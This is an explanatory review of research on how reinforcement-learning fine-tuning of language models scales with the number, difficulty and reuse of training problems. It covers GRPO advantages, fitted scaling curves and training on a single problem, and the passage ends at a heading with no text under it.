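# How reinforcement-learning fine-tuning scales with the size and difficulty of its training data

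## What is varied and what is measured when a language model is fine-tuned by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning (RL fine-tuning) is further training for a language model that can already write text and answer questions. The model answers the same question several times, a scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and an update changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make well-rewarded answers more likely. The reward can come from a second network that imitates human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the final number matches the known solution or whether a program passes its tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models after pretraining, introduced the term for replacing the learned reward network with a checking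 function.

Researchers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. How much a model gains depends on how many problems it trains on, how hard they are for it and how long it trains. In 2025 and 2026, several groups varied these factors in controlled experiments, mostly on open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their papers use the same terms, but sometimes define them differently.

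*Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025), a collection of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, contains only open-ended questions with a single answer that a program can verify. It excludes proofs and multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, whatever its reasoning. The collection was narrowed from 643,374 candidates to 251,122 problems, including 47,010 multiple-choice questions that were rewritten as open-ended ones.

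### One update, step by step

Most of the experiments use an update rule with the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced along with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. At each step the trainer picks a batch of problems. For each problem the current model writes a group of G complete answers, or rollouts; sampling is random, so the answers differ. The checker gives each answer a reward, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better that answer did than the rest of its group:

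advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 3 are right, so the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375. For right-or-wrong rewards with k right answers out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, the form that Bay and Yearick (2026) use in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Here it is √15/8 = 0.484. Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero. The update raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones, in proportion to their advantages. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so a mistake in an answer that ends up right is reinforced along with the rest.

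If all 8 answers are right or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean (1 or 0, respectively), so every advantage is zero and the problem gives no learning signal at that step. Only an informative group, one with both right and wrong answers, gives a signal. How often a problem yields such a group depends on its pass rate p, the probability that the current model solves it.

GRPO's full objective limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and it often includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. This penalty applies even to unanimous groups, whose advantages are all zero, so these groups can still change the model. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, recommends dropping unanimous groups from the batch for this reason.

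The reward, too, often depends on more than correctness. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on generated puzzles. For the counting puzzles, the reward was 1 for a correct result, plus up to 0.1 for a tidy format, minus 0.1 for each reasoning step beyond the fifth, with a maximum deduction of 0.3. Under such a rule, eight wrong answers can still earn eight different rewards, and GRPO will then train the model only on format and brevity.

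A common variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example would then be +0.625 and −0.375.

### Problems, steps and visits

The dataset size N is the number of different training problems. A step is one parameter update on one batch, and the step budget is the number of steps that the experimenter allows. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. The reuse factor is the number of times each problem comes up during the run, which is the same as the number of epochs. One identity ties these together:

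steps × problems per step = dataset size × reuse factor

Both sides count visits, which are occasions when the model attempts a problem. The same 50,000 visits can be 50,000 problems visited once each, 2,000 problems visited 25 times each, or 500 problems visited 100 times each.

It follows that nobody can change the dataset size and leave everything else alone. Bauer and colleagues gave every run on a puzzle family the same number of steps and compared sets of 100, 200 and 500 problems. The identity gives the number of visits that each problem received:

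| Puzzle family | Steps | Problems per step | Total visits | Visits per problem, N = 100 | N = 200 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 300 | 8 | 2,400 | 24 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Graphs | 300 | 4 | 1,200 | 12 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Spatial | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 40 | 20 | 8 |

Any difference between the 100-problem and the 500-problem model is thus a joint effect of more variety and fewer visits.

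The other obvious design keeps reuse constant and lets the number of steps grow with the data. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models of five sizes on 50,000 mathematics problems in batches of 512, so one pass takes about 98 steps. In these runs, a model that has seen more problems has also received more updates. To separate the two, they also ran an experiment that held the total number of visits constant, drawing smaller subsets and repeating each one until it reached that total. Increasing the batch size in proportion to N would keep both steps and reuse constant, but each update would then average over more problems.

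"Batch size" sometimes counts problems and sometimes answers. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) report a batch size of 8 and one full pass over 7,473 problems, with the last checkpoint at step 7,473. These figures are consistent only if each batch holds the eight answers to a single problem. In the runs of Bauer and colleagues, batch size must count problems, because a batch of 4 answers could not hold a group of 8.

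The other is "reuse", which here means returning to a problem and sampling new answers. A trainer can also take several gradient steps on the same answers, but the Skywork team found that taking two or four steps per batch made test accuracy plateau sooner and at a lower level than taking a single step on fresh answers.

### What counts as a hard problem

Some studies use difficulty labels that people assigned. The labels in MATH, a set of 12,000 training problems from school competitions, range from level 1 to level 5. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained only on level 3 and above, which left 8,890 problems. Difficulty for humans can also be estimated by fitting a score to contestants' success rates.

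Other studies grade a problem's difficulty by how often outside models solve it. Bauer and colleagues gave each puzzle once to ten models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. They labelled a puzzle easy if at least 67% of the models solved it, medium if 34 to 66% did, and hard if 33% or fewer did. Their easy-only sets contain only puzzles labelled easy, and their mixed sets take about a third from each label. Albalak and colleagues used a single model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 attempts per problem. It solved 36.5% of the problems in Big-Math in less than a fifth of its attempts, and 28.6% in more than four fifths.

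The definition of difficulty closest to how GRPO works is the pass rate of the model being trained. The Skywork team sampled 16 answers per mathematics problem from each of the two models they were about to train and discarded problems that a model always or never solved. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses 8 answers and counts a problem as hard when all 8 fail. With so few samples, a problem counted as hard may still be solvable, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all 8 attempts in about two cases out of three.

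The same problem can land in different tiers under these definitions, partly because people and models find different things difficult. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, which annotators had sorted by the number of reasoning steps required. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the models. A problem, or a near copy of it, may also have appeared in a model's earlier training data. The Skywork team found questions that were missing essential information, such as one that asked which number is greater than 0.7 but listed no numbers. A person could not answer them, yet the model had produced the "correct" answer at least once in 16 attempts.

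The same problem can also be harder for one model than for another. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 24% of a set of coding problems on every attempt, while its 32-billion-parameter one solved 45.4% of the same set. A panel that includes the strongest commercial systems can rate a puzzle as easy even if a 4-billion-parameter model usually fails it. Before training, the small model used by Bauer and colleagues scored between 26 and 31% on their three test sets.

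Pass rates also change during training. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, through one pass of GRPO and re-estimated each problem's pass rate from 32 answers at every checkpoint. The average rose from 0.655 to 0.798. Of the 270 problems that began in the middle band, between 0.375 and 0.625, only 56 (20.7%) were still there at the end. Some of that turnover is measurement noise, since an estimate from 32 answers is easily off by 0.09, but tiers assigned before training clearly go out of date. The ranking of problems was more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between first and last pass rates.

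The best definition of difficulty depends on its use. The pass rate predicts whether a group will be informative now, while human labels stay fixed as the model changes. Lugoloobi and Russell found that a simple linear readout of a model's internal activations could recover human-based difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.58 for model-based difficulty. They conclude that human labels are the more stable signal. However, the human scores were for competition problems and the model-based ones were for GSM8K, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the label from that of the problem type.

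### What the experiments measure

The usual measure is test accuracy, the share of problems that the trained model answers correctly on a test set held out from training. Tan and colleagues plot test loss, which is one minus accuracy. Some groups let the model give its single most probable answer. Others sample several answers per problem and average the results, which matters on small tests. The 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, has 30 problems, so with one answer per problem, a lucky answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

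A test is in-distribution when its problems come from the same source as the training problems, and out-of-distribution when they come from elsewhere. Tan and colleagues tested on 500 problems held out from their training pool, and on other mathematics benchmarks, code, logic puzzles and science questions. They call all the mathematics tests "in-domain", which is a looser standard than in-distribution. Tests can also differ from the training data in difficulty. Bauer and colleagues test every model on easy, medium and hard puzzles together, so the test closely resembles a mixed training set, but much of it is harder than anything in an easy-only one.

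Two runs with identical settings end at different accuracies because several steps, including the sampling of answers, are random. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices, so repeating a run with different seeds shows how much accuracy varies. Li and colleagues used three seeds, and Tan and colleagues ran each configuration three times. Bauer and colleagues ran each configuration once, citing the cost.

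Many small experiments also save compute by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. LoRA adds to each large weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension is the rank. A 2,000 by 2,000 matrix has 4 million entries, while an add-on of rank 64 has 256,000. Bauer and colleagues used that rank and trained about 100 million of their model's 4 billion parameters, in 5 to 12 hours per run on four graphics processors. They cite earlier work in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning, but using it is another difference between their setup and a full-scale run.

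### Why the amount of data may matter differently than in pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that people wrote, and its error falls along a smooth power law as the data, the model and the computation grow. Tan and colleagues looked for similar laws in RL fine-tuning, but there are reasons to expect a different shape. A pretraining text stays the same each time the model sees it, whereas in RL fine-tuning the model learns from a new answer that it writes each time it returns to a problem. Because the model has also changed since its last attempt, returning to a problem can teach it something new, and a small set of problems may remain useful for longer than a small set of documents would.

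However, new answers to a problem help only while some are right and some are wrong. The model learns nothing more from a problem once it always solves it, and nothing at all from a problem it never solves. The number of problems it learns from is therefore smaller than N and changes during the run.

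## How does test accuracy change as the number of training problems grows?

Test accuracy rises slowly as a model trains on more problems, and larger models gain more from extra problems than smaller ones do. The most detailed measurements come from Tan and colleagues. The first version of their paper, from September 2025, covers 54 experiments on Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. They trained base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruct models, which have also learned to follow instructions. Both kinds came in five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same 50,000 problems and tested it on the same 500 held-out problems.

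### A straight line with a shallow slope

With test loss (one minus accuracy) on one axis, the number of problems seen on the other, and both axes logarithmic, each model's results fall roughly on a straight line:

log(loss) = −k × log(data) + constant

The slope k measures how fast the loss falls as the data grows. The equation is equivalent to loss = constant × data^(−k), so each doubling of the data multiplies the loss by 2^(−k), whatever the starting point. For the 14-billion-parameter base model, k is 0.0739, so a doubling multiplies the loss by 0.95, cutting it by about 5%. For the 0.5-billion-parameter base model, k is 0.0070, and a doubling cuts the loss by about 0.5%.

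| Parameters | Base: slope k | Error cut per doubling | R² | Final accuracy | Instruct: slope k | Error cut per doubling | R² | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.0070 | 0.5% | 0.48 | 7.0% | 0.0054 | 0.4% | 0.31 | 7.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.0268 | 1.8% | 0.80 | 11.6% | 0.0065 | 0.4% | 0.29 | 13.8% |
| 3 billion | 0.0181 | 1.2% | 0.62 | 18.2% | 0.0164 | 1.1% | 0.57 | 21.6% |
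| 7 billion | 0.0409 | 2.8% | 0.79 | 33.8% | 0.0469 | 3.2% | 0.81 | 38.0% |
| 14 billion | 0.0739 | 5.0% | 0.92 | 45.0% | 0.0504 | 3.4% | 0.82 | 48.8% |

A 5% cut in the error is relative, so it adds fewer than 5 percentage points of accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter base model finished with an error of 55.0%, and one more doubling of the training data would lower that to about 52.3%, a gain of 2.7 points in accuracy. The 0.5-billion model would gain less than half a point, or about two more right answers on a 500-problem test. Halving the 14-billion model's error would take about 12,000 times as much data, or 600 million problems, if the trend held that far.

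R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of the loss that the line explains. It is high for the largest base model and low for the small models, which improved so little that much of the variation in their loss is due to chance. The slopes do not rise steadily with model size. The 1.5-billion base model has a steeper slope than the 3-billion one and four times the slope of its own instruct version. The overall trend is still clear, since both 7-billion models have much steeper slopes than any smaller model. Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models gain richer knowledge from pretraining, which RL fine-tuning can then use.

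These slopes describe only the held-out problems from the training source. On other mathematics tests, including GSM8K and AIME, the error fell modestly but fairly consistently, mainly for the larger models. It stayed flat on a programming test and a set of science questions. The 14-billion-parameter models got worse at logic puzzles as their mathematics training went on.

### Problems, steps and difficulty rise together

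The line follows a single training run, not separate models trained on 10,000 problems, 20,000 problems and so on. The point at 10,000 problems shows the model after about 20 steps, and the point at 50,000 shows the same model at the end. Extra steps could produce the whole slope even if the variety of the problems made no difference.

Tan and colleagues also fitted the loss against the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For the 14-billion-parameter base model, the slope was 0.0680, close to the 0.0739 for data. Their appendix explains that if every problem takes the same amount of computation, total computation is a constant times the number of problems. On a logarithmic axis, this constant shifts the line sideways without changing its slope, so the two fits describe the same measurement.

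The problems also get harder as their number grows. Before training, the researchers sorted them from easy to hard by the 7-billion-parameter instruct model's pass rate, so the first 10,000 are the easiest fifth and the last 10,000 are the hardest. A 0.5-billion-parameter model reaches the hardest fifth after only 80 updates and probably fails many of those problems on every attempt, which would flatten its accuracy curve. The published slope therefore combines the effects of more problems, more steps and harder problems.

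### Repeating a smaller set

To separate the effect of problem variety from that of training steps, Tan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on smaller subsets, repeating the problems to keep the total number of visits constant. Accuracy barely changed up to a reuse factor of 25, but it was worse at 100. If the total is 50,000 visits, these factors correspond to 2,000 and 500 different problems. The researchers concluded that final performance depends much more on the number of steps than on the number of unique problems. So for these models, most of the change in accuracy with dataset size in the main experiment probably comes from the number of steps. Other experiments go further and train on a single problem.

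The reuse experiment also changed the order in which the model saw easy and hard problems. Each subset ran from easy to hard, and every pass repeated that order. At 512 problems per step, a set of 2,000 lasts about four steps, so the model goes from easy to hard every four steps instead of once in 98. A set of 500 does not fill one batch, so no ordering remains. Losing the ordering could explain some of the drop in accuracy at high reuse, but the experiment cannot show how much.

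The runs were also short. Training for 1,000 steps on the same 2,000 problems would mean 256 visits to each, far more than the number at which accuracy had dropped. A set large enough for 98 steps may be too small for 1,000, so the number of problems needed depends on the number of steps. In Bauer and colleagues' comparison of 100, 200 and 500 puzzles, most of the reuse factors fall within the range where the 7-billion-parameter models showed no harm.

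### What the revised paper changes

A revision from December 2025 extends the main experiment to models of 32 and 72 billion parameters and brings the number of trained models to 63. It keeps the conclusion about reuse. The main addition is a formula for how the slope depends on model size:

k(M) = k_max / (1 + M₀/M)

Here M is the model's number of parameters, k_max is the ceiling that the slope approaches, and M₀ is the size at which the slope reaches half of that ceiling. Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 32 billion parameters, and its prediction for 72 billion was close to the measured slope. Beyond 32 billion the slope grows little. With the same amount of computation, the 32-billion model is ahead of the 72-billion one at first because it can take more steps. The formula cannot reproduce the reversal between the 1.5- and 3-billion base models in the first version,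 because its slope always rises with size.

An appendix to the revision drops the constant slope. In its more detailed account, the slope is close to zero with very little data, steepest at an intermediate amount that depends on the model, and close to zero again with a great deal of data. A straight line would then describe only the middle of an S-shaped curve. The researchers present this as a discussion and leave several of its terms undetermined.

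### Where more variety did help

The weak effect of variety in the reuse experiment contrasts with older results from game-playing agents. In 2018 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels, which let them train agents on a chosen number of levels and test them on new ones. Agents overfitted even with thousands of training levels, playing new levels noticeably worse than familiar ones. They also overfitted in Procgen, a later set of 16 generated games, and in some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. These agents learned from scratch, whereas a language model has seen a great deal of mathematics before RL fine-tuning starts. Much of its improvement may come from using methods it already knows more reliably, and a small set of problems can be enough for that.

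Results for computer use, where a model operates software through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, look more like those for the games. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, built a dataset in which each task consists of an instruction, a starting state for the software and a program that scores the final state between 0 and 1. They trained the same 35-billion-parameter model, which initially scored 53% on a benchmark of desktop tasks, in separate runs on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 of these tasks with the same settings. The 12,000-task run rose above the initial score earliest, reached the highest peak and showed no sign of levelling off, while the two smaller runs levelled off closer to the initial score.

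The three runs used the same settings, so at any given step the model trained on 1,400 tasks had practiced each task about 8.6 times as often as the model trained on 12,000. The comparison is therefore also a test of reuse, and its result differed from the one in mathematics. The most likely reason is the variety of the tasks. The full dataset spans 110 environments, of which 16 are desktop programs and 94 are simulated websites. If 1,400 tasks are spread evenly over them, each environment gets about 13, and practice with a spreadsheet may help little with a mail program. The evidence is also weaker than in mathematics. Wang and colleagues ran their largest experiments with one seed each and compared the three dataset sizes as smoothed curves, so the order of the three results is more certain than the size of the gaps between them.

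They also tested variety separately, in a setting that took less compute, where the model imitated successful attempts by a stronger model and received no reward. Increasing the number of environments from 10 to 80 while keeping 3,000 examples helped modestly. Doubling the examples to 6,000 across the same 80 environments helped more. They conclude that more examples alone cannot substitute for diverse environments, but the experiment doesn't establish this because it had no run with 6,000 examples from only 10 environments.

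In image generation, more training prompts are not always better. *Carve3D* (2023) applies RL to a model that draws four views of one object, and rewards it when the views are consistent with a single 3D shape. In a doctoral thesis that covers the method, *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation*, Li (2026) found that the reward rose smoothly with batch size when the number of prompts was optimal. The optimal number seems to be small. The 2023 experiments used batches of 768 samples and kept the last 76 rewards for each prompt, which covered about three batches. Three batches hold 2,304 samples, so there were roughly 30 prompts, each with about 25 samples per batch. A larger batch could hold more prompts with the same number of samples each, which would explain why the best number of prompts should grow with batch size.

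### More problems or more computation

In pretraining, data and computation mostly grow together, because a model reads most texts only once or a few times. In RL fine-tuning, a trainer can increase computation without adding problems by running more steps, sampling more answers to each problem or allowing longer answers.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) varied computation while keeping the training data fixed. It used about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held out for testing, so more computation meant more passes through the same problems. With the standard batch of 48 problems and 16 answers per problem, one pass took about 1,000 steps and 1,500 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The comparison runs of 16,000 GPU-hours therefore made roughly ten passes. The whole study used more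 than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters.

They fitted the average pass rate on the held-out problems, R, with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computation spent so far, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the pass rate that the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The fit to the longest run gave B = 1.70 and A = 0.645. With that B, a model has made 76% of its total gain at twice C_mid and 91% at four times C_mid.

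The curve, when fitted to the early part of a run, forecast later training in the same run well. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the 8-billion run closely matched its progress up to 100,000. For a much larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours forecast the run up to 45,000. The method does not predict one model's curve from another's, and it needs a training recipe that stays stable. The starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many answers ran past the length limit.

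Khatri and colleagues also tried the power law commonly used in pretraining, which approaches a ceiling from below. When they fitted it to the long run's data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the estimated ceiling was 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem. When they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours, the estimate fell to 0.74. The real curve flattened out near 0.65, and the S-shaped fit gave a ceiling of 0.645 for both ranges. They estimated the uncertainty of the ceiling at about 0.02 from three repeats of their final recipe.

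Some implementation details changed the accuracy ceiling by more than that. In one comparison, higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the training recipe was in place. With the total batch size fixed, sampling 8 answers per problem worked about as well as sampling 32 answers per problem for a quarter as many problems. With smaller batches, however, accuracy on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training source kept rising.

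None of this shows what would happen with 5,000 or 500,000 problems. The researchers state that the equation holds for a fixed model and fixed training data, and they leave a law that covers the amount of data to future work.

### Why the fitted curves are hard to tell apart

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which accuracy rises by a constant amount each time the computation doubles. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the total computation. At 512 problems per step, the mathematics run made about two passes through its data by step 200 and almost four by step 350.

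The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. Beyond it, the mathematics run followed the simpler curve more closely, while the mixed run levelled off and the simpler curve overshot it by a growing margin. The forecasts were good for mathematics tests and less reliable for programming and planning. Cheng and colleagues also proved that both curves are good approximations over a limited stretch of training, in a simplified model where training mainly shifts the choice between reasoning strategies. A good fit to part of a run is therefore weak evidence for either curve.

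| Curve | Equation | At very large amounts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in the error | loss = constant × data^(−k) | Error falls to zero | Tan and colleagues: mathematics, one pass |
| Log-linear | R = R₀ + b × log(C/C_ref) | Accuracy rises without limit | Cheng and colleagues: better for the mathematics run |
| S-shaped (log-sigmoid) | R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B) | Accuracy approaches A | Khatri and colleagues: forecasts to 2–3 times the fitted range |

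The 14-billion-parameter base model in the first table has an error of 55.0% and a slope of 0.0739. For this model, doubling the data adds 2.7 points of accuracy under the power law and 2.8 under the log-linear curve that matches it at the starting point. Ten times the data adds 8.6 and 9.4 points, and a thousand times adds 22 and 28. Under an S-shaped curve already close to its ceiling, the gain would be almost zero in all of these cases.

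## How can one or a few training problems be enough?

A single training problem can be enough when the model already has most of the ability the test measures, because training then mainly makes it use that ability more reliably. In the clearest case, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters improved as much from one problem as from 1,209. Models with less mathematics in their pretraining gained less from one problem and more from larger sets.

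### One problem against 1,209

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model that Alibaba pretrained on extra mathematical text. They copied one problem 128 times to fill a batch, sampled 8 answers to each copy and ran GRPO for up to 2,000 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. Average accuracy across six mathematics tests was 17.6% before GRPO, 35.7% after training on one problem, 36.6% on two, 35.9% on 1,209 and 36.7% on 7,500.

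The team saved the model every 20 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average on those same six tests. Picking the best of up to 100 checkpoints slightly inflates every score, so differences of less than a point are not meaningful here. The 18-point rise is far too large to come from this selection.

Training on one problem doesn't save computation, since every step still needs 1,024 answers. To choose the problem, Wang and colleagues first trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps, or about 53 passes, and recorded its accuracy on each problem in each pass. They then ranked the problems by how much that accuracy varied across passes, measured by its variance, with the highest first. The problem used to reach 73.6% ranked 13th.

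The ranking mattered little. Of 14 problems the team tried one at a time, 12 raised the model's best MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points, including the one that ranked last of all 1,209. The two exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer in the dataset and one that was too hard for the model. The model earned almost no reward on either, yet its accuracy still rose by 18 and 9 points, respectively.

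The top-ranked problem, which reached 72.8% on MATH500, is not hard. It gives the wind pressure on a sail at one wind speed and asks for the speed that produces another pressure. The last step is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.70. Before training, the model usually got everything right up to that step, and 57.8% of its answers ended in 12.7. Only 6.3% ended in 12.8, the slightly wrong value the dataset lists as correct. Training therefore rewarded a rounding error at first, but this did little harm. The best MATH500 score was 74.8% with the original label and 73.4% with the label corrected to 12.7. Training on the cube root alone worked less well, averaging 30.0% across six tests, against 35.0% for the whole problem.

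### Why test accuracy rises after the problem is solved

With one problem, training accuracy gets close to 100% before step 100. Test accuracy keeps rising long after that, a pattern Wang and colleagues call post-saturation generalization. With the sail problem, the six-test average rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the 13th-ranked problem, it rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

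A model can keep learning from one or a few problems under GRPO because its accuracy on them never quite reaches 100%. A group of eight right answers gives no learning signal, but a group with a wrong answer does. Suppose the model solves a problem 99.9% of the time. A group of eight then has a 0.8% chance of containing a wrong answer, so in a batch of 128 groups, about one group per step still gives a signal. In that group, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and each right one gets +0.38, so a rare mistake produces a strong correction.

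The entropy term helps the model keep making such mistakes. This part of the training objective favours spreading probability over more possible next tokens, whether or not the answer is right. Without it, the model improved little after step 150. Adding it improved scores by 2.3 points on average, and sampling the training answers more randomly added another 0.8. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the entropy term pushes the model to try new ways of reasoning, while training on the one problem penalizes those that lead to wrong answers.

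The model began to overfit only after about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, or 1.4 million sampled answers. Its answers to that problem became long, unreadable mixtures of languages that still contained the correct calculation. Its answers to test problems stayed readable, and at step 1,860 it still scored 74% on MATH500. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) likewise concludes that a model can overfit to its training problems and still score well on tests.

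The reverse happens with larger training sets. In the run on 1,209 problems, training accuracy was still rising at step 2,000, but test accuracy had hardly moved since step 1,000. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model trained for 20 passes over the MATH set. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while its accuracy on held-out problems stayed around 72%.

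### Drawing out what the model can already do

One problem contains almost no mathematical knowledge, so the ability that improved must mostly have been in the model before training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the reasoning ability and that training draws it out. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL fine-tuning, likewise argues that small-scale runs mostly sharpen existing ability, and that accuracy levels off once training has drawn all of it out.

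Part of the gain is format correction. Only 60% of the untrained model's MATH500 responses had a final answer in the box that the checker reads. To measure how much this mattered, the team trained on the sail problem with a reward for any readable answer, right or wrong. The resulting model scored 65.4% on MATH500 and 29.2% on the six-test average, compared with 72.8% and 35.0% when the reward required the right answer. The format reward alone produced 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the gain on the average.

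However, training did more than teach the model to box correct answers it was already finding. A larger language model searched the untrained model's full responses and found a correct answer in 35.8% of them, almost exactly the share that the automatic check had passed. The more likely problem is that about 40% of the responses ended in repeated text, which can stop the model from reaching an answer. By step 60, the model boxed an answer in 97.4% of its responses and scored 69.8%. The next 1,800 steps added only about four points.

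Training with only the entropy term and no reward also raised MATH500 accuracy, from 36.0% to 63.4% in 20 steps. Further training made the output random and reduced accuracy to zero. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 6.2 points in 4 steps, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 7.0 points in 10. Wang and colleagues suspect that these gains, too, come mostly from format correction.

Perhaps the most direct evidence comes from prompting the model without training it. When the team put the sail problem and a solution written by the model itself into the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. The model reached 79.2% when trained on the problem instead. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 59.0% with the prompt alone. Alibaba's own instruct version of the smaller model scores 73.4% without this training, so the base model trained on one problem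 had only caught up with it.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) provides a little evidence from a newer model family. It describes runs in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on six problems, one at a time, with a reward derived from its own outputs instead of correct answers. The answers with the highest reward were mostly wrong, yet the model went from wrong to right on two unseen problems. Two test problems are too few to support a firm conclusion.

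Training on one problem raised the six-test average by 18 points, and training on 7,500 raised it by only one more. Comparing a model trained on 500 problems with only the untrained model would therefore attribute to the 500 problems a gain that almost any one of them could have produced. A better baseline is the same model trained for the same number of steps on a single problem, or with a format reward. A flat curve of accuracy against dataset size for a model that already has the skill also doesn't predict a flat curve for one that lacks it. Tan and colleagues also used Qwen2.5 models in the reuse experiment where they found that variety had a weak effect, so that result may not hold for other model families.

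### Models with less mathematics behind them

Wang and colleagues trained five other models on the sail problem and on larger sets. The table below gives averages across six tests, in percent. The last column shows the gain from one problem as a share of the gain from 1,209 problems.

| Model | Untrained | 1 problem | 4 problems | 1,209 problems | Share of gain from 1 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
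| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 49.1 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | not tested | 38.2 | 58% |

Training on one problem nearly matched training on the full set only for the two mathematics base models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 16 problems to come close, at 21.0%. The Llama model barely improved on any set, so its 65% is a ratio of two very small gains. Its accuracy also started to fall before step 200 in almost every run. The comparison is slightly unfair to the other models, because the team chose the sail problem using a run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

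Wu, Wang and colleagues (*Mirage or Method?*, 2025) tested whether such results depend on how well the model already knows the task. Training on one puzzle generally improved performance on puzzles of the same kind. They also trained with random rewards, which can only draw out existing ability. This raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 57.5% on MATH500 but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 32.5% to 26.8%. Qwen2.5-7B initially solved only 1.5% of the logic puzzles in SynLogic. Training raised this to 10.2% with random rewards and 42.6% with correct ones. So RL fine-tuning can teach an unfamiliar task, but it then needs accurate rewards.

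Another possible reason for Qwen's advantage is that its pretraining data included the test problems. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed 21.2% of them word for word, against 3.8% for the Llama model. But contamination cannot fully explain the advantage. On a set of problems about newly defined mathematical operations, neither model could complete any of the texts, yet random rewards still raised Qwen's accuracy from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%.

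### Eight problems against 2,048

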